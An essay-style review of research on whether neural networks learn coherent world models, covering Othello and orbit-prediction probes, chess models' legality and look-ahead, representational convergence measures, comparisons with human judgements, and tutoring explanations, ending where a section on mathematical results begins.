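Suppose an Othello game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Black plays D3, White plays C3 and Black plays C4. If Black plays C4 first and D3 third, with White still playing C3 in between, the game reaches the same board, with black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4 and white discs on C3 and E5. A network that reads the moves receives two different lists, but any question about the final board has the same answer for both.

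Vafa and colleagues take a network that has already learned to predict moves, and then:

1. They give every board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all the lists leading to one board share its label.
2. They train the network a little further on 100 labelled lists.
3. They record which labels it gives to other lists.
4. They go back to the original network and repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all.

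They can't mark the network's labels as right or wrong, because a board outside the 100 examples could have had either label. Instead they compare pairs of lists, *x* and *x*′. If φ(*x*) is the board that a list leads to and *m*(*x*) is the network's label for it, the two measures are

same-state score = *P*[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)]

different-state score = *P*[*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)].

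After rescaling, a score of 1 on either measure is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. A network that answered 1 to everything would get a perfect score on the first measure but fail the second.

The Othello experiment used only openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. Otherwise, a network could have done well just by detecting which moves the players had made, without computing where the discs were or what colour they had become.

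### Lily pads and Othello boards

They also tried a much simpler world. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads, where a frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The network receives only the calls, and the state is the pad the frog is on.

Networks of five designs did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the row got longer. The table gives their scores for five pads and for Othello. The transformer is the design behind most language models.

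| | Five pads: same state | Five pads: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. It was then trained on random labels, as was a transformer that had never seen a game. The one that had never seen a game scored 0.71 for treating two routes to the same board alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart. Learning to predict moves had made the network no better on the first measure and worse on the second.

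Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together states in which the same moves are legal. For instance, the frog can make any of the three moves from the second, third or fourth of five pads. All five networks were worse at telling two states apart when the legal moves were the same. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on the others. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, their boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of moves.

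But the networks must have learned more than these groups. A frog on the second pad can jump right three times and a frog on the fourth only once, so a network that always predicts legal calls has to distinguish the two. Most pairs of Othello boards with the same legal moves also lead to different legal moves later in the game. The experiments in which researchers edited a network's internal board also suggest that the networks learned more than the groups. It seems that the networks track the state well enough to predict moves, but that they don't reliably use it after brief training on a new task.

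Random labels are also a harsh test. On most real questions, similar boards have similar answers, and a network that assumes this will lose marks on the second measure. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three more natural questions about the board, and here learning to predict moves first helped a good deal:

| | Transformer without earlier training | Transformer trained to predict moves |
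|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

They report that networks with better scores on the probe did better on these questions, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Of the five trained networks, the RNN was the best at telling boards apart but the worst on all three questions. So the link between the probe and useful transfer is less clear than they suggest.

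### Good orbits and bad forces

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton's laws gave much the same predictions, but also applied to the tides and the path of a cannonball.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

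They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, the strength of this force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

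Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used software that searches for a short formula to describe the network's predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of data. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state of each system, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

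They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test data, and software of this kind returns a formula even when no simple one exists. More likely, the network's predictions did not follow any simple law.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work it out from the positions. To make the test fairer, Vafa and colleagues revealed the force at two points on each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. This time the formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

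### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for any two words, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained network's vectors and got an *R*² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clumps. They argue that a network that represents distance this poorly can't compute a force that depends on it.

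This may not be the full explanation, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly and must have represented them accurately in some form. But Liu and colleagues did show that the number of bins matters. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, the error of the map was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of positions in the training data. Doubling the bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2.

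Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, probably because small errors build up when a network makes each prediction from its own earlier ones. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best network that used bins.

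What this network had learned depended on how many past positions it could use. When it could use the last 100, a linear probe could recover the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the probe could recover the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

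Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short interval Δ*t*. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position now and **a** is its acceleration towards the star, its next position is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ **r**ₜ + (**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁) + **a**(Δ*t*)².

A network that sees only a few of a planet's recent positions has to work out the star's pull, because the planet's next step is its last one bent slightly towards the star. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse works better for this task because it averages out the noise, and the networks that saw more positions did make more accurate predictions. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore does little to make it learn about forces.

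So training a network to predict positions can lead it to represent forces, if its design favours them. The version of *From Kepler to Newton* published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning stresses that the design can be quite general, without building in much about the law. That is true of the noise and the plain coordinates, but less true of the limit of two positions. That limit made the predictions worse, so a researcher who did not know Newton's laws would have had little reason to choose it.

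Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which can find information that a network doesn't use. They did not test whether their network could learn forces from a few examples. The star's mass was the same in all their orbits, so the network did not need to learn the effect of mass.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks learn forces from limited data, and they kept the bins. They trained each network on 25 force values per orbit, then scored it by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. An ordinary network scored 0.337. Another scored 0.544 after it was given positions relative to the star and extra training in predicting how its own representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. This is a clear improvement,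 but a score of 0.544 is equivalent to being about 57 degrees off every time, and the comparison rests on a single training run of each network.

### Whether intuition needs the underlying law

People can judge where a thrown ball will land without knowing equations. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests that they extend a familiar curve, much as his network extends an ellipse. He suggests that this is just as accurate for the purpose and takes less effort, and concludes that the same world can have more than one good model.

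If he is right, the orbit network could still have something like intuition even though it failed with forces. Simon's account of intuition requires only that a familiar cue calls up the right answer, and people who catch balls well may be very bad at calculating forces. The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that a network which predicts well must have found the law behind what it predicts. Sutskever's claim about predicting text is close to that idea, although he was talking about much larger models and far more varied data.

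A network may be more likely to learn about forces if it has to predict many kinds of motion. Liu points out that fitting ellipses works for planets but is useless for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws apply to both.

### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

A network can also fail at the task it was trained on when tested on carefully chosen cases. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks, each with 86 million weights, on lists of chess moves. Some learned from random legal games and others from games played by people or chess programs. The networks trained on the most data predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

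The researchers call a network "sound" if it never predicts an illegal move, whatever legal moves came before. To look for counterexamples, they wrote a program that plays White against the network. At each turn, the program considers every legal move, however bad, and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

None of the 24 networks was sound, and the program forced most of them into an illegal move in nearly every game. A network trained on 16 million human games held out better. It made an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with an opening from its training data. When the games began with random legal moves instead, it did much worse:

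| Random moves by each player at the start | Games with an illegal move, against the program | Games with an illegal move, against random play |
|---|---|---|
| None (opening from the training data) | 39% | 11% |
| 10 | 67% | 24% |
| 20 | 79% | 36% |
| 30 | 86% | 50% |

The network had apparently seemed reliable because sensible play led to positions like those it was trained on. Chase and Simon's chess master also lost his advantage when the pieces were placed at random, but he would still have known how a bishop moves. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network has to work out the position from a list of moves. A person doing the same after 30 random moves by each side would surely make some illegal moves too.

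Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the networks' activations. In one of their weaker attacks, they chose White's moves to make the probe misread the board. In 81% of the cases where this attack led the network trained on human games to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board as the probe read it. The network therefore made these moves even though its activations contained the information that they were illegal.

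The chess probes read only the last layer, and by then a network may have finished using the board to choose its move. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board at earlier layers, so the apparent conflict with the Othello result, where changing the internal board changed the moves, may not be real.

Other studies have found similar gaps between how well a model performs and what it has learned. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the inductive bias probe, in which a model's implied map of New York contained many streets that do not exist. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026), agents controlling simple simulated machines earned high rewards even though their internal predictions of the machines' motion were inaccurate.

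### Models that have read about Newton

Most of these networks are small and learned from only one kind of data. A language model trained on human text has a great advantage over them because the text includes Newton's law and thousands of worked examples. The model only has to apply the law where it is relevant, not discover it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. In one example, the value is 0.00002907673 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and 0.00002909341 when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each value by the squared distance from the star gives 0.0212 both times. A model could therefore have tested the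 law of gravity on the given values and used it to fill in every gap, but most of the models' answers were poor.

All three models must have learned the law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Recognising the type of problem is a large part of expert intuition. Still, the test covered only five solar systems, and it did not measure quick judgement because it set no limit on how long the models could reason. The researchers couldn't run their full test, which involves retraining a model many times, because the developers had not released the models' weights. Even with the weights, the retraining would have been expensive.

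Wolfram and Schein looked for a consistent picture of the world in GPT-4o's errors in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. The model made the same mistakes when they reworded a question or translated it into another language. But when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way, its answers often disagreed. Such a model might, for example, give a distance between two cities that does not fit the locations it gives for them.

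Some of what language models learn carries over to new tasks. Llama 3.1, for example, uses the same neurons to add in both sums and calculations with months. Addition appears in text in many forms, so a model has much less to learn if it reuses one method for all of them. Storing a fact or skill in a way that other tasks can use helps a model much less if that fact or skill nearly always appears in the same form.

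## Comparing representations between models and with people

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. Text and photographs are both records of the same world. If networks trained on text represented things in the same way as networks trained on photographs, it would be hard to argue that text leaves out what pictures contain. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to texts and images.

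### Captions and their pictures

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The score is the average share that match, which is 1 if all the neighbours match and about 0.01 if they match only by chance.

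Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They expect convergence partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. They also give a mathematical argument, in which networks learn how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. These associations are much like the ones that explain the circle of months. If every event has exactly one description and one picture, two descriptions occur together as often as the two matching pictures, so networks trained on text and networks trained on images learn the same associations.

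One caption fits many pictures. Huh and colleagues also concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. More detailed captions did raise the score.

A collection of 1,024 pictures is also very sparse, so the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle. In a collection of millions, a vision model can match the car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still thousands of times better than chance. Agreement held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories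 but arrange the things within each category differently. They also found that scores level off with more recent language models.

This makes the convergence found so far weak evidence against a limit on what text can teach. Browning and LeCun's examples of that limit were irregular shapes and brushwork, the kind of detail on which the two types of model differ. They did not deny that a reader could learn that cars are like other cars.

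### Asking a text-only model to see

Two of the same researchers tested whether a prompt could bring a text-only model closer to a vision model. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only models from the Qwen3 family and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene described. They then averaged each model's activations while it wrote 128 pieces of text. In the largest model, the "see" prompt made the arrangement of the captions more like a vision model's and less like an audio model's. The "hear" prompt did the opposite.

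One caption was about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without either prompt, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a South Korean cultural centre. With the "see" prompt, it described the rice, egg and toppings, and the nearest captions were about other food.

Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the match, so the details had to suit the scene. The model also had to write something before the researchers took its activations; otherwise, the prompts made the match worse.

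Wang and colleagues could tell "see" from "hear" responses by their position along a single direction in the activations. When they compared a random response of each kind, this position put the two in the right order 97% of the time for picture captions and almost always for sound captions. This may show little more than that the model writes different things when asked to see and to hear. When a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy only slightly, from 64.78% to 67.14%.

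The experiment shows that a text-only model can supply fitting details about scenes it has never seen. But the match with vision models is again measured by comparing neighbours among about a thousand captions, and a model can put fried rice next to spaghetti if it knows only that both are food.

### Scores that unrelated networks can reach

Another common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* and *Y* hold two networks' activations for the same items, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted. Then

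CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If each network had only one activation, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if one network puts three items at −1, 0 and 1 and the other puts them at −1, 1 and 0, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. With many activations, CKA compares the whole arrangement of the items, and rotating or enlarging an arrangement makes no difference.

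Unrelated networks still score above 0, however. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score rises with the number of activations per item. Their analysis implies that two unrelated sets of random activations, with *d* per item and *n* items, score about *d*/(*d* + *n*). With 2,000 activations and 200 items, that is 0.91. Real activations are less random, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still makes wide networks look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the scores of deep networks.

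To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs usually reached. Before the correction, CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

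Even this more modest conclusion rests on the collection of 1,024 pictures, in which ten neighbours are about 1% of the total. Koepke and colleagues therefore think it, too, reflects only broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to the original hypothesis in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that it claims one of the strongest kinds of agreement, while shared neighbours are evidence of one of the weakest.

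### More alike on the problems they fail

If networks converge because they represent reality correctly, their representations should be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, using the 14 smaller models for their main comparisons. They found more similarity on the problems that fewer models solved. CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved.

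The pattern varied by subject. The difference was only 0.007 on common sense, and it was reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it.

They also split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. This may be right, but the layer where a probe can predict success is not necessarily where the model decides. Late layers also prepare the next piece of text to output, and models from different families divide text into different pieces, so their late layers could differ even if their reasoning did not.

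Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612 in the same comparison. This is a problem for anyone using these scores, because the networks' shared design and input can evidently produce a high score without any learning. The networks' unusual width does not fully explain the result, since untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435).

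Usama and Chang then tested a probe trained to predict one model's successes on another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They take this to mean that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. But the probe found so little information that there was little reason to expect removing it to change many answers.

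### Same output, different arrangement

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two networks can do the same thing with different representations, and different things with the same representations. Their proof concerns simple networks that turn an input *x* into hidden activations *W*₁*x*, and these into an output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any matrix *Q* that has an inverse,

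(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

The hidden activations change, but the second set of weights undoes the change before it reaches the output.

For instance, suppose a network outputs the sum of two activations, and three items have the activations (1, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 0). The outputs are 1, 4 and 2, and the first item is closer to the third than to the second. If the first activation becomes ten times larger but counts one-tenth as much in the sum, the activations are (10, 0), (10, 3) and (20, 0). The outputs are the same, but the first item is now closer to the second than to the third.

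Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its answers on the training items. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but give different answers, because they combine the activations differently.

Networks that produce the same outputs sometimes must also have similar representations. The simple networks that best withstand small random changes to their weights must all place the items at the same relative distances, which depend on the task. Neither good performance on new examples nor resistance to noisy inputs requires this. Braun and colleagues think ordinary training may favour networks that withstand weight changes, which would explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. But training does not guarantee this, since Kumar and colleagues' two networks drew the same skull and represented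 it differently.

### Slang, sarcasm and reading speed

Comparisons with people are harder because researchers cannot read a person's representations directly. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, such as "This food is gas", on 40 questions about their tone and meaning. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the prompt. The distances between sentences, calculated from these ratings, matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.64.

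They suggest that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. But they calculated the distances from ratings, not activations, so both figures compare outputs. The distance between two sentences also includes the random errors in both sets of ratings, which could account for some of the drop. The study is better evidence about which judgements are difficult for models. The models generally matched people better on plain and emotional sentences than on idioms, jokes and slang. Larger models from Google's Gemma family were not consistently closer to people.

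Earlier studies had found that large models predict reading times worse than small ones do, but those studies used only the models' final predictions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took the activations at each layer of 21 models and converted them directly into predictions of the next word, skipping the remaining layers. They then tested whether each word's surprisal under these predictions helped to predict how people responded to it, beyond what its length and frequency already explained.

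Inner layers of large models predicted 15 sets of human data as well as small models did, or better. Early layers tended to fit fast responses and late layers slow ones. For one collection of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading speed by 23.6 on the researchers' scale, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. In a slower task on the same stories, where people chose which of two words continued the sentence, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last.

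This parallel with quick and slow judgement did not hold everywhere. In one set of brain recordings, whether the first or last layers fitted best depended on the method used to convert activations into predictions. Larger models also have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances of a good fit.

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) traced how predictions form across the layers of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, and found that the three models use very different computations. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia, among other models. If both can predict how fast people read, that does not show which of them, if either, processes text the way people do.

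### Predicting brain activity

Other researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, then fit a linear regression that predicts the recordings from a model's activations for the same words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) connects this work to the convergence hypothesis by treating brain activity as another view of the reality behind text and images. If that is right, whatever moves models towards a shared representation should also make them better at predicting brain activity.

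A regression of this kind resembles Goldberg's formulas for predicting clinicians' judgements. It uses whatever combination of activations predicts best, and a larger model provides more activations to combine. Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. They avoided the problem by using a single surprisal value for each word.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on pairs of artificial networks whose computations they knew. Whether one network's activations could predict another's depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each network kept, and only slightly on whether the two did the same task. A network that kept a lot of information about its input could predict the activations of a network doing a different task. Language models keep a lot of information about the words they process, and a listener's brain responds to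 the same words, so a model could predict brain activity well without processing language as the brain does.

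## Expert judgement in chess, mathematics and research

A chess program running without search plays the move its network ranks highest, which is about as close as a machine comes to a master's rapid play.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from ten million online games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. A network with 270 million weights then learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

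The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3% of which had starting positions that appeared in its training data. Its rating against other programs was much lower, but those ratings are useful for comparing systems that learned in different ways. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a program that learns by playing against itself.

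| | Learned from | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model | Text | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, without search | Its own games | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Its own games | 2620 | 99.6% |

A lead of *d* rating points corresponds to an expected score of

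1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Search is worth 396 points to Leela, so Leela with search would take about 91% of the points from Leela without it.

Both strong networks got their quick judgement from slow search. One learned from Stockfish's calculations, and Leela's network learns to predict which moves its own search will examine most. The language model had no search to learn from and presumably picked up chess from games in its training text. Later language models can also reason about a position in words, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that none had reached competition level that way, as far as its authors knew.

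Quick judgement sometimes succeeds where search has trouble. The networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) can detect a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. A program that searches ahead finds no breakthrough in such a position, but it can't rule out one beyond the depth it has searched.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well such judgement carries over to unfamiliar positions in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's preferred move, then gave it starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The network's move was legal 96% of the time. It was one of Stockfish's top three choices 52% of the time, compared with 79% on ordinary positions. A starting position has about 20 legal moves,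 so a random legal move would be in the top three about 15% of the time. Much of the network's judgement therefore carried over, though less than its knowledge of the rules.

### Outplaying the players it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained their networks on games by much weaker players. Each network had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in written records of human games. The researchers gave the networks no board, rules or evaluations of moves. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500.

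Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a network that samples moves according to its own probabilities can't beat the best of these players. It may do so if the temperature *τ* is low enough. This is a setting that changes each move's probability *p*ᵢ to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*).

Suppose three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With *τ* = 1 nothing changes. With *τ* = 0.5 they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and with *τ* = 0.001 the network almost always plays the first move.

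At that lowest temperature, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 95% against them. The low temperature works like the majority vote that lets a model outperform the people it imitates. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably the ones where a blunder would have decided the game.

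The third network did not outplay the people whose games it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that outplaying them depends on varied data. The other two networks learned from written records alone and did outplay the people they learned from, but only reached the level of a decent club player. The networks in the table that learned from search became much stronger, because search gave them evidence about which moves work.

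### Calculation inside a single pass

A network that answers at once may still be calculating between its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in Leela's network with the search switched off, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position and has to output only the knight move.

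Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activations for the square of the third move, such as h4, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The effect for even the most sensitive unrelated square was less than a third as large, measured in log odds. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

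The result comes from puzzles selected as likely to need look-ahead, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. But it complicates the definition of intuition as judgement without deliberate steps, because here the steps exist and someone watching only the moves wouldn't know.

The network sometimes finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet its separate estimate of who was winning favoured the right move in 97% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues' tests still showed look-ahead in these positions, so the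 calculation had not failed. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White's queen can give checkmate immediately. Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced largely separate pathways for the candidate moves and found that one defensive concern had too much influence. The network's choice of move therefore seems to depend on several partial judgements that can outweigh each other, much like the clues that language models combine when they add.

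It is less clear whether the network uses human chess concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect concepts such as a well-supported knight in Ruoss and colleagues' network. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% accurate in later ones. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien. But the early layers are close to the raw position, so a probe could partly compute the concept from the position itself, and the later layers need to keep only the information that matters for choosing a move.

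### Putting tutors' skill into words

In many jobs, people want a system that performs well and also an explanation of the skill that beginners can learn from. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could provide such an explanation for maths tutoring.

The data came from real lessons with young children. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and is paired with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert teacher wrote later. In one lesson, a child said that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, had ten left. The novice praised the attempt and gave the child a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

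GPT-4o read 320 of these excerpts and listed the steps it inferred in the experts' thinking. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used three steps that other researchers had drawn up after interviewing four expert teachers. Each of 456 people who had never tutored maths received one set of steps, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts'.

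| Guidance for novices | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the excerpts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, with no limit | −0.09 |

The novices in the last row roughly matched the experts, though the margin of error is about 0.7 either way. They scored 0.82 points higher on caring than novices who had the interview steps, but the two groups did not reliably differ in usefulness. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of this group's replies began with something like "Good try".

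The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, as one of about ten possible strategies, so it is a poor example of knowledge that experts cannot express. GPT-4o may simply have put the advice where a beginner would act on it.

A second experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, gives better evidence of something specific to maths teaching. Its replies scored about the same overall with general tips from a college web page as with the inferred steps, but the inferred steps made them more useful, by 0.40 points. The experiment also suggests that the steps came from the examples. One to three excerpts produced much worse guidance than a large number, and an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced steps that didn't help at all.

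Experienced tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Cho and colleagues didn't give the new replies to any children or test whether the experts follow the steps.

### Three mathematical results

Mathematicians often speak of intuition when they choose which problem to attack or judge which approach might work. AI models contributed to three major results in 2026.

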